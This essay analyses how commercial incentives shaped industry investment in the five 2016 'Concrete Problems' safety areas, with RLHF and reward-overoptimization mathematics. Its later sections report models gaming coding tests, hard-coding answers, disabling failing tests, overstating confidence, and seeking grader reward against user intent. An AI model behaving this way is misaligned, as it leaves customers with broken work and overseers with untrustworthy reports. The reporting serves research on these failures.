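# Commercial incentives and the 2016 list of AI safety problems: which ones drew industry investment

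## The five safety problems of 2016 and what a commercial incentive is

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), is a paper about accidents in machine learning, where systems learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error. It lists five problems that researchers could start on immediately and proposes experiments for each. Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley, though Christiano did part of his work on the paper at OpenAI.

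*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. It excluded privacy, fairness and deliberate misuse, and avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines on the grounds that they invited loose speculation. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman hoped the list would bring more people into safety research.

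One interpretation of the decade that followed is that companies invested mainly in the problems whose solutions improved their products. On this reading, they put money and staff into human feedback, reward model quality and robustness, but not into side effects or safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues did not predict which of their problems companies would take up.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

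Much of the list concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The rule that computes the reward is the objective function. Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by the point at which a design fails, and illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Side effects are changes a system makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. They can arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning will knock over a vase if going around it takes longer, because its objective gives no value to the rest of the room. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the office also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. One remedy in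 the paper was to penalize the agent's overall impact, which works only if someone can first define "impact".

In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new ones. Amodei and colleagues linked this to Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the reward depends on how much bleach the robot uses, for example, it may pour bleach down the drain. They also warned that a reward function learned by a neural network depends on a great many variables, and if any combination of their values gets an absurdly high score, an agent may find it.

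Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when its designer can recognise good work but cannot check all of it. The real test of the robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as looking for visible dirt. These miss some mistakes, such as throwing away a stray phone along with a stray sweet wrapper. Amodei and colleagues proposed a formal version in which the agent sees its reward on only a fraction of its attempts (10 per cent in one suggested experiment), but researchers grade it on all of them. One approach is to train a second model to predict the missing rewards.

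Safe exploration is the problem of keeping an agent from causing disasters while it learns. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not know. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The common exploration methods of 2016 chose some actions at random, or assumed that unfamiliar actions would turn out well, and did nothing to avoid the disastrous ones.

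Robustness to distributional shift concerns systems deployed in conditions unlike their training data. In the paper's notation, the designer trains a system on a distribution $p_0$ and deploys it on a different one, $p^*$. The system should often perform well on $p^*$ and should recognize when it is performing badly. A cleaning robot trained in a factory might use chemicals too harsh for an office, or wash the office pets with soap. Some of the paper's authors had seen this problem in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings transcribed noisy speech badly but with high confidence.

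### Matching the claim to the list, and splitting it in two

The three things that companies supposedly paid for have slightly different names from the 2016 problems, and some match those problems less closely than others.

Human feedback means training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. It belongs to scalable oversight because those judgements are expensive, so a limited number must guide a lot of training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a company collects human preferences, trains a reward model to predict them, and trains the main model on the predicted scores. This is close to the 2016 idea of predicting missing rewards. Scalable oversight covers more than human feedback, so spending on human feedback addresses only part of the problem. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*,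 put RLHF in the same category as more speculative methods, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They also pointed out that RLHF itself faces the oversight problem once people can no longer evaluate the outputs.

Reward-model quality falls under reward hacking, because a flawed reward model is the kind of learned reward that Amodei and colleagues thought an agent might exploit.

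Robustness loosely matches the fifth problem, since the word now also covers inputs designed to make a system fail. Amodei and colleagues mentioned such inputs mainly as a weakness of learned rewards, and they classed attacks by malicious people as security, outside the five problems. Counting defence against attackers as work on the 2016 problem makes the claim easier to confirm, so spending on that defence should be counted separately.

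The claim has two parts. The predictive part is that the commercial value of solving a problem explains how much companies invested in it. The advisory part is that commercial value helps a researcher or funder decide which problem to choose. The advice does not follow from the prediction. Even if commercial value did explain the spending, one person might conclude that the place to work is where the companies are, with their data, computing power and users, while another might conclude that companies will do that work anyway. Delaney and colleagues leaned towards the second conclusion when they warned that funders who ignore companies' likely research may pay for duplicate work. But they also said that their analysis, which left out how promising each line of research was and whether it might do harm, could not identify good funding opportunities on its own.

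### Three channels

Here, a commercial incentive means a company's expected gain from solving a problem. Delaney and colleagues studied Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and identified three ways such gains arise.

The most direct incentive is usefulness, when the research makes the product better. RLHF began as a safety technique, but it also made models far more helpful, because a model trained this way responds to what the user asked instead of merely continuing the text. Reputation is also an incentive, because a trusted company attracts staff and customers more easily and has something to lose from a public failure. Regulation gives a company reason to do research that helps it comply, for example with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable.

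Any of the three incentives can also discourage safety work. Delaney and colleagues suggested that a company might hold back from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for fear that progress would lead to burdensome rules that depend on it. A company that builds deliberately deceptive models to study them may later look more negligent in court, because there would be proof that it knew of the danger. Some safety work could also make a product worse. Delaney and colleagues thought that limits on power-seeking might reduce the economic value of an AI agent. An agent that hesitates before every change it makes to its surroundings might also be less valuable, which would discourage investment in avoiding side effects.

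Commercial incentives also depend on how soon research produces benefits. RLHF and debate fall under the same heading, but Delaney and colleagues thought debate was less attractive to corporate decision-makers because it still needed years of research, while RLHF produced benefits quickly.

Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of the analysis. The founders of all three companies had large-scale AI risk in mind, but Delaney and colleagues could not tell how such values would affect which research topics the companies chose. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, made the same simplification more bluntly in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They did not find it plausible that companies care only about profit, but they assumed it to study a kind of worst case, and warned that treating companies this way can make the assumption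 come true. Staff may have worked on what they cared about, which is another possible explanation for the pattern the claim predicts.

### Who bears the harm

An unsolved problem can hurt the paying customer, people outside the sale, or the company itself while it trains the system. The company's incentive to solve it depends a good deal on whom it hurts.

Markets give some protection when customers bear the harm. Askell and colleagues give the standard argument that if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones, they pay less for the unsafe ones or go elsewhere, and the seller also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. But they doubted that buyers of complex AI systems could judge how safe those systems are.

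It also doesn't cover people who bought nothing. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Economists call the harm to pedestrians a negative externality, and companies can be expected to spend too little on reducing it unless liability or regulation makes them pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, adds that incentives are weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is an AI system that produces intimate images of people without their consent, where the harm falls on the people depicted.

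Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". On their account, a change that everybody welcomes doesn't need to be prevented. They used "externality" loosely, to mean harm to anyone whose interests the task leaves out. Economists use the word for effects on people outside a sale, which excludes harm to the robot's buyer. In their terms, the problem has two parts: side effects that harm the buyer and side effects that harm other people.

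If the robot breaks a vase in the office, it damages the property of the firm that bought it, so the maker can expect a complaint and perhaps a refund or a lost customer. If the robot's bucket leaks into the office downstairs, the maker loses little unless a court or regulator steps in, because the people there have no contract with the maker. Both accidents happen because the robot doesn't account for its surroundings, but the maker could teach it to protect its owner's belongings without teaching it to avoid damage downstairs. A firm has more reason to fix side effects that harm its customers than those that harm other people. The claim therefore predicts attention to user harm once products can cause it and less attention to third-party harm, not neglect of side effects in general.

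Accidents during exploration are mostly not an externality, because a company whose robot helicopter crashes in training usually loses its own helicopter. The company therefore has every reason to avoid crashes, but it has reason to fund research on safe exploration only if nothing cheaper works. Amodei and colleagues observed that real projects can often use a fixed rule, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, and that training robots in simulation was already common. Because these substitutes are cheap, the claim predicts little research on safe exploration.

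Even harm to customers does not guarantee that the developer of a model will act, because its customers are often companies with customers of their own. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, say travel agencies with chatbots. Firm $i$ has a cost per unit of output of

$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(n_i^{\text{eff}})^{\beta}}, \qquad n_i^{\text{eff}} = k_i + (n+1)^{\rho}.$$

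Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ scales the extra cost from safety failures. The provider collects $n$ examples for safety training, which benefit every firm, and firm $i$ collects $k_i$ examples, which benefit only that firm. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly accidents decline as examples accumulate, and $\rho$ discounts the provider's examples because a firm's own data fit its task better. Accidents cost the firms money, while the provider gains from safety only through the access fees it negotiates.

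Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't cover the whole benefit. The model is theoretical, uses no data on actual spending, and covers lower-impact errors such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Still, it gives a reason to ask whether a developer can charge for a fix as well as whether its customers want one.

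### Research that rivals can copy

Some of the value of research results also goes to people who didn't fund the research, regardless of who bears the harm. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow worked out the consequences, Nelson in a 1959 paper on basic science and Arrow in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

Arrow gave three reasons why private firms spend less on research than would be best for society. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure a firm against failure without weakening its motive to succeed. A firm can capture only part of the value of what it finds. Once produced, information costs almost nothing to reuse, so the best price for society is zero, but at that price nobody earns anything from producing it.

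Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents only partly solve this. In Arrow's example, a firm discovers through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat. The firm might charge people who use the metal for its heat resistance, but it has no workable way to charge someone who is prompted by the discovery to test related metals. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change employers.

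The shortfall is worst for basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for more research. Arrow thought such work was likely to have commercial value for a firm only if the firm could keep others from using it. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, revisited both papers and repeated their conclusion that companies spending their own money will do little basic research. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, explains that an idea is worth less to any one buyer than to everybody who could use it, and that people who will receive the benefit anyway have no reason to pay. Fifty years on, the economist Manuel Trajtenberg found that the logic still held, though he asked how large the underinvestment is.

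Some big firms do run programmes of basic research, and Nelson tried from the start to explain why. Part of his answer was that a company with many products has more chances to use an unexpected result. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, gives other motives. A firm may need to take part in a research community to follow it, and in some unusual markets basic research shows buyers that the firm is competent. Individual researchers may also want things that their employer does not. All of these could apply to an AI company that publishes safety research of no use to its current product.

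Nelson also came to dislike explaining every non-market institution as a fix for a market failure. Universities have their own traditions and strengths, and much basic research is done with practical problems in mind. So if academics did most of the work on a problem from the 2016 list, that does not necessarily mean companies considered it and rejected it.

The argument suggests that, within each of the five problems, firms would prefer work tied to their own models and data over general theory. A company that collects human judgements of its own model, and trains a reward model on them, can keep both to itself even when the method is public, so rivals have to pay for their own. But every competitor can use a general definition of "side effect" once it is published. Amodei and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they contrasted ad hoc fixes and case-by-case rules with a unified approach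 to accidents. The argument is therefore consistent with a company spending heavily on safeguards against particular side effects and nothing on the general problem.

It is less clear how far AI companies behave this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that economic theory pointed towards underinvestment in reducing risks, but that empirical evidence was scarce.

### Counting what companies spend

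Industry investment covers staff, computing power, published papers, and the training or safeguards that a company builds into its products. None of these alone is a good measure of total investment.

Papers are the easiest evidence to count, but Delaney and colleagues, who counted them, acknowledged that this method misses some research. Companies keep some safety research private because publishing it would help competitors, attackers or foreign governments, and sometimes because nobody wants to write the paper. The count also excludes some published work, because a paper qualified only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. Each paper was assigned to only one of eleven categories. Neither side effects nor safe exploration is a category, even though the 2016 list was one of the sources for the categories, so the table cannot directly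 show how much companies published on either problem.

Companies also don't withhold research at random. They would most like to keep methods that make a model both safer and more capable from their rivals, so paper counts probably understate spending where the claim expects it to be highest. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private, because attackers could learn from it. There is also a bias in the other direction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep companies from studying or publicising findings that could hurt their products, which would include damage a product does to its surroundings. A company that has published nothing about side effects may have done no work on them, or may have done some and not published it.

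Safety headcounts depend on how companies label their teams. The people who gather human feedback may sit in a product team, and a company can raise its safety headcount by renaming a department. Computing power is hard to divide between safety and other work because one training run can make a model both more helpful and less offensive. Delaney and colleagues conceded that safety research has no clear boundary with capabilities research. Tsoy measures investment by the number of examples collected for safety training, which is easy to define in a theoretical model but seldom visible from outside a company.

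Product safeguards have the advantage that outsiders can often see them. If a program asks for confirmation before it deletes a file, somebody at the company thought deletion was a problem. But outsiders cannot tell from the safeguard whether it took a year of research or an afternoon.

### What the claim predicts

The claim is empty if the only evidence that a problem had commercial value is that companies invested in it. Estimates of that value need other evidence, preferably from before the companies invested.

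The 2016 paper mentions a few commercial incentives in passing. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues expected that learning from sparse rewards would probably be useful whether or not it helped with safety. For distributional shift, they wrote that a speech system that could detect its own uncertainty would "obviously have practical value". Reward hacking could already lose companies money in advertising, where a faulty feedback loop in an ad-placement system temporarily reduced revenue. For safe exploration, they noted that fixed rules often sufficed, though a principled method would simplify design. For side effects, the closest they came to a business case was suggesting that learning what not to disturb might help a system transfer its training to new tasks. These remarks are weak evidence and were not a ranking by profit, but they predate most of the spending and put the five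 problems in roughly the order that the claim requires.

The test needs two further conditions to be fair. First, the claim has to be about the work companies added after 2016, not the size of the whole literature, because some problems had already been studied more than others. Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five in 2016, and found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking. Second, the prediction for side effects has to change once companies sell systems that act directly on the world, because Amodei and colleagues expected more harm from these systems and only limited harm from those that just make recommendations.

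| Problem | Where the commercial value lies | What the claim predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Human judgements make models more useful | Heavy investment in feedback methods that work now, less in methods for outputs people cannot judge | Little spending on feedback, or early heavy spending on methods with no product in sight |
| Reward hacking | Errors in a learned reward spoil the product | Rising investment as companies train on learned rewards, aimed at faults that users notice | Companies ignore hacks that customers complain about |
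| Robustness to distributional shift | Products meet unfamiliar inputs, and attackers | Investment where failures reach customers, the press or regulators | Equal spending on failures that touch no product |
| Side effects | Little, until products can damage customers' property | Little investment at first; later, safeguards against user-borne harm ahead of third-party harm | Heavy investment before such products exist, or neglect after customers lose files |
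| Safe exploration | The company bears the harm, but simulation and fixed rules avoid it cheaply | Little research, unless agents have to learn where mistakes are costly | Sustained investment while cheap substitutes still work |

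## Human feedback and reward models as safety research that improved products

Human feedback is the strongest example of safety research that improved products. In 2017 safety researchers tried it on Atari games and simulated robots. By 2022 OpenAI had used it to train the language models it sold, and had measured how much the models improved on customers' prompts.

The 2016 paper nearly described the first experiment in advance. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent should be able to learn Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals. They expected this to be useful even apart from safety, and thought training a model to predict the missing rewards might be "eminently feasible" because many reinforcement learning methods already contained something similar.

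### From Atari games to language models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran that kind of experiment a year later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Three of them worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had helped write the 2016 list. They wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as scrambling an egg. An agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to score. So people compared a few short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a second neural network learned to predict which clip they would prefer.

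The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors usually needed three to five seconds to choose between them. Agents learned most of the games and robot tasks without seeing the real score, using between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time per task. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand.

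At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of the language model GPT-2. For continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86 per cent of the time.

Training the models to summarise took 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The models skipped an article's preamble and copied whole sentences from the rest, and Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers". The labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences. If so, the models learned to exploit the labellers' shortcut, which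 is reward hacking in the sense of the 2016 list.

### How the training works

The version that reached customers was InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that predicts the next word of a text. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then compared the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores for its answers.

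A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. It learns from people's choices between answers, without target scores. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two answers' scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one to the other.

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

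Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. If $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose a customer asks for a summary of a contract, and the reward model scores a clear answer 1.5 and a rambling one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the contractor comparing them prefers the clear answer is 0.73. If the contractor prefers it, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the contractor prefers the rambling answer, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores together almost three times as hard.

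People often disagree about such choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In one test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors 70 per cent of the time. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once so that each reading produced more comparisons, up to 36 pairs for nine answers.

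In the last stage the language model writes answers and shifts towards those that score well. Without a restraint it would drift towards anything the reward model happens to overrate. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the new model gives answer $y$, $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the new model is penalized for drifting from the original. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the text coherent and varied, and to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores were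 meaningful.

To continue the example, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write the clear summary. The penalty is 0.3, which leaves 1.2 of the original 1.5. Suppose the reward model also mistakenly gives 2.0 to a string of flattering nonsense. The original model hardly ever wrote such things, so the new model would have to make it about 22,000 times as likely. The penalty would then be 1.0, leaving 1.0, and the clear summary would still win. But the nonsense would win if the reward model gave it 2.5, so the penalty protects only against small errors in the reward model.

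### What InstructGPT did for OpenAI's customers

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT mainly on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's API, through which outside developers use its models, and tested it on prompts from other customers. About 40 contractors judged the answers. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions.

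The extra training took little computing. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at a million billion operations a second. Teaching the largest model to imitate the contractors took another 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60, so the two stages together added less than 2 per cent. Paying contractors and running experiments cost extra, but the total was still a fraction of the cost of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was then a better use of money than training bigger ones, so even a company with no interest in safety could have had reason to do it.

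These figures measure the preferences of contractors following OpenAI's instructions rather than sales. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not limited to the people whose data trained it.

Human judgement also suited the tasks customers wanted done. Researchers outside OpenAI had trained models to follow instructions using public datasets, which consist mostly of tasks that a computer can mark. Such tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 78 per cent of the time over a model trained on FLAN, a collection of these public datasets.

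The improvements were larger where failures harmed the customer. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When prompts asked for respectful language, it gave about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and InstructGPT did no better on tests of social bias. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3.

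Ouyang and colleagues thought this obedience was perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, although they asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The pattern matches the claim's prediction, because invented facts hurt the customer, while toxic text more often hurts somebody else. But the evidence comes from only one family of models, and OpenAI already planned to train later ones to refuse some requests. Delaney and colleagues judged that feedback training had since become reasonably effective at preventing offensive replies, which protects a company's reputation.

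The paper also contains an early version of this claim. Feedback training at first made the model worse at several public language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training, and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

### Why the work began and why it grew

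Commercial incentives explain the growth of this research much better than its beginning. In 2017 neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had a language model to sell, and Christiano and colleagues cited the 2016 list among the concerns behind their work. They also gave another reason, that solving the problem would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. Academics had already been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years, and Christiano and colleagues made the same basic approach work with large neural networks.

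Even InstructGPT came from OpenAI's alignment team. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to improve a particular product, but said their own aim was to advance alignment. They worked with real customers partly because use in production shows which techniques work. So the team used a product partly as a means of doing safety research, which reverses the direction of influence the claim assumes.

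Learning users' preferences is still a typical part of the training that follows text prediction, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) mentions workers hired through data companies whose tasks include choosing between answers. Companies have also used AI to replace some of the people who give feedback. In constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count of company safety papers, at 39 per cent.

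Companies probably would not have kept paying for work on human feedback and reward models if it had made their models less useful. Whether the work's success was good for safety is a separate dispute.

### Why a better reward model is worth paying for

The reward model's mistakes end up in the product. InstructGPT hedged on easy questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, from the cannonball's size to its distance from the pumpkin.

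Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a flawed reward model harms results. All three worked at OpenAI, and John Schulman also co-wrote the 2016 list. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

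The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. They called this overoptimization. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

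$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for drifting. In both formulas, $\alpha$ measures the early gain and $\beta$ the damage from optimizing too far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

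The best-of-$n$ formula shows why a company would pay for a better reward model. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is 1.0, which the company reaches by picking the best of about 150 answers. By $d = 4$, the gain has fallen back to zero. A reward model that halved $\beta$ would double the peak reward without any change to the language model.

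Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty, by contrast, gave no higher gold reward for a given amount of drift, and in these experiments it had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

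Later work found the same problem elsewhere. Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons and skip the separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, and on how far the model may drift, $K$, measured as KL divergence. In a simplified model they proved that

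$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the spread in quality among possible answers and $p$ is the share of them that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, a law of this form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

Because of the logarithm, paying for many more human judgements brings only modest gains. If $2p$ is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. Extra drift doesn't help either once the comparisons have run out. Companies therefore have a good reason to look for rewards that don't need a person.

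### Reward hacking in models that write code

In programming, the reward can come from running the finished code against a set of tests. Flattery and hedging don't help code pass, but a model can still game the tests. For example, if a program should sort any list of numbers but is tested on only three lists, a model can write code that recognises those three and returns the expected answers. It can also switch off the tests it would fail, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write test answers into their code and play down problems to score well.

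Customers have good reason to care about this kind of reward hacking. The sorting program fails on the fourth list, the customer is left with a broken program, and anyone who reads the code can see why. A company that sells coding models therefore has a strong incentive to stop its models from gaming tests. The incentive is weaker when customers check only that the tests pass, because the fault may then surface months later and look like an ordinary bug.

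Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of the faults one company looks for. Outside users who tried the model before its release complained of invented data, overconfident claims that it later took back, and unfinished work. Anthropic automatically screened 15 per cent of its reinforcement learning records. It also used AI summaries to review more than a million training records, and found "a surprising number" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on. The model had improved substantially on a separate measure of how readily it admits to bad or lazy work.

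Most of these findings correspond to things customers complain about. But by examining the model's internal workings, Anthropic also detected cases where the model took account of how a grader would score it without mentioning this in its written reasoning, which a customer could not have noticed. The company was therefore checking for more than its users had reported, though it didn't disclose in the system card how much it spent on either kind of check.

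Anthropic had reason to look further, because cheating on tests can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking in production training. Training that rewarded open cheating made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those they had trained on. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the cheating, so the model does not disobey its instructions when it cheats. Højmark and colleagues add that the model may still pick up bad habits.

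A customer annoyed about skipped tests gains nothing from inoculation prompting by itself, because it is meant to stop the cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour. Commercial incentives easily explain work on gamed tests, but they explain inoculation prompting only if Anthropic expected the wider misbehaviour to reach its products or damage its reputation. Otherwise, the company's researchers may have cared about it for other reasons.

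### Oversight of work that people cannot check

Reward models and AI feedback reduce the human labor that oversight requires, but they don't help when the work is too difficult for the people checking it. If people can't tell a correct proof from a persuasive wrong one, a model trained to predict their preferences will learn to score proofs by how persuasive they are.

Debate and amplification are attempts to deal with this difficulty. In debate, two AI systems point out flaws in each other's reasoning, in the hope that a human judge will find it easier to recognise a flaw that way than to find it alone. In amplification, a person works with many copies of a moderately capable AI system that they already trust, and together they should do better than the person alone. Developers then train a stronger system to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process with the stronger system as the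 assistant.

Delaney and colleagues reasoned from incentives that companies would prefer feedback training because it benefits them sooner. Their count of papers doesn't separate feedback training from debate and amplification, and companies don't publish what they spend on each. The main evidence that debate and amplification received less money is therefore that feedback training became routine in products, while neither of the other two did.

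Feedback training and debate allow a rough comparison. Christiano and Amodei worked on feedback training in 2017 and published the proposal for debate with Geoffrey Irving in 2018. Their values were presumably the same both times, but only feedback training soon improved a product. This supports the incentive explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that debate is harder to get working. Usefulness and ease are difficult to separate here, because a method that works early can also improve a product early.

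Companies did some work on the difficult cases. Ouyang and colleagues described human feedback as a building block for several proposals to supervise systems more capable than people, and pointed to earlier work on producing book summaries, which people struggle to check. Delaney and colleagues also mention experiments in which a weak model evaluated a much stronger one, to prepare for a time when people must evaluate models more capable than themselves. This work had little immediate product use, so it is some evidence against a strict version of the claim.

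The commercial value of checking difficult work may also be growing. A chatbot user can usually judge a paragraph, but someone who asks an agent for ten thousand lines of code can't read them all. If customers start paying for assurance that the work is sound, companies will have a reason to fund checking methods that had no market in 2018.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Some failures of oversight improve a model's scores. In one test, a user asked an OpenAI model for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking, which means that a model considers whatever scores its output and does what it expects to score well, even when its user or developer wants something else.

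Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, with no notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. It is then hard to detect, because it gives the same answers as a model that does what its developers intend. Asking it directly is also unreliable, since models often recognise such questions as tests.

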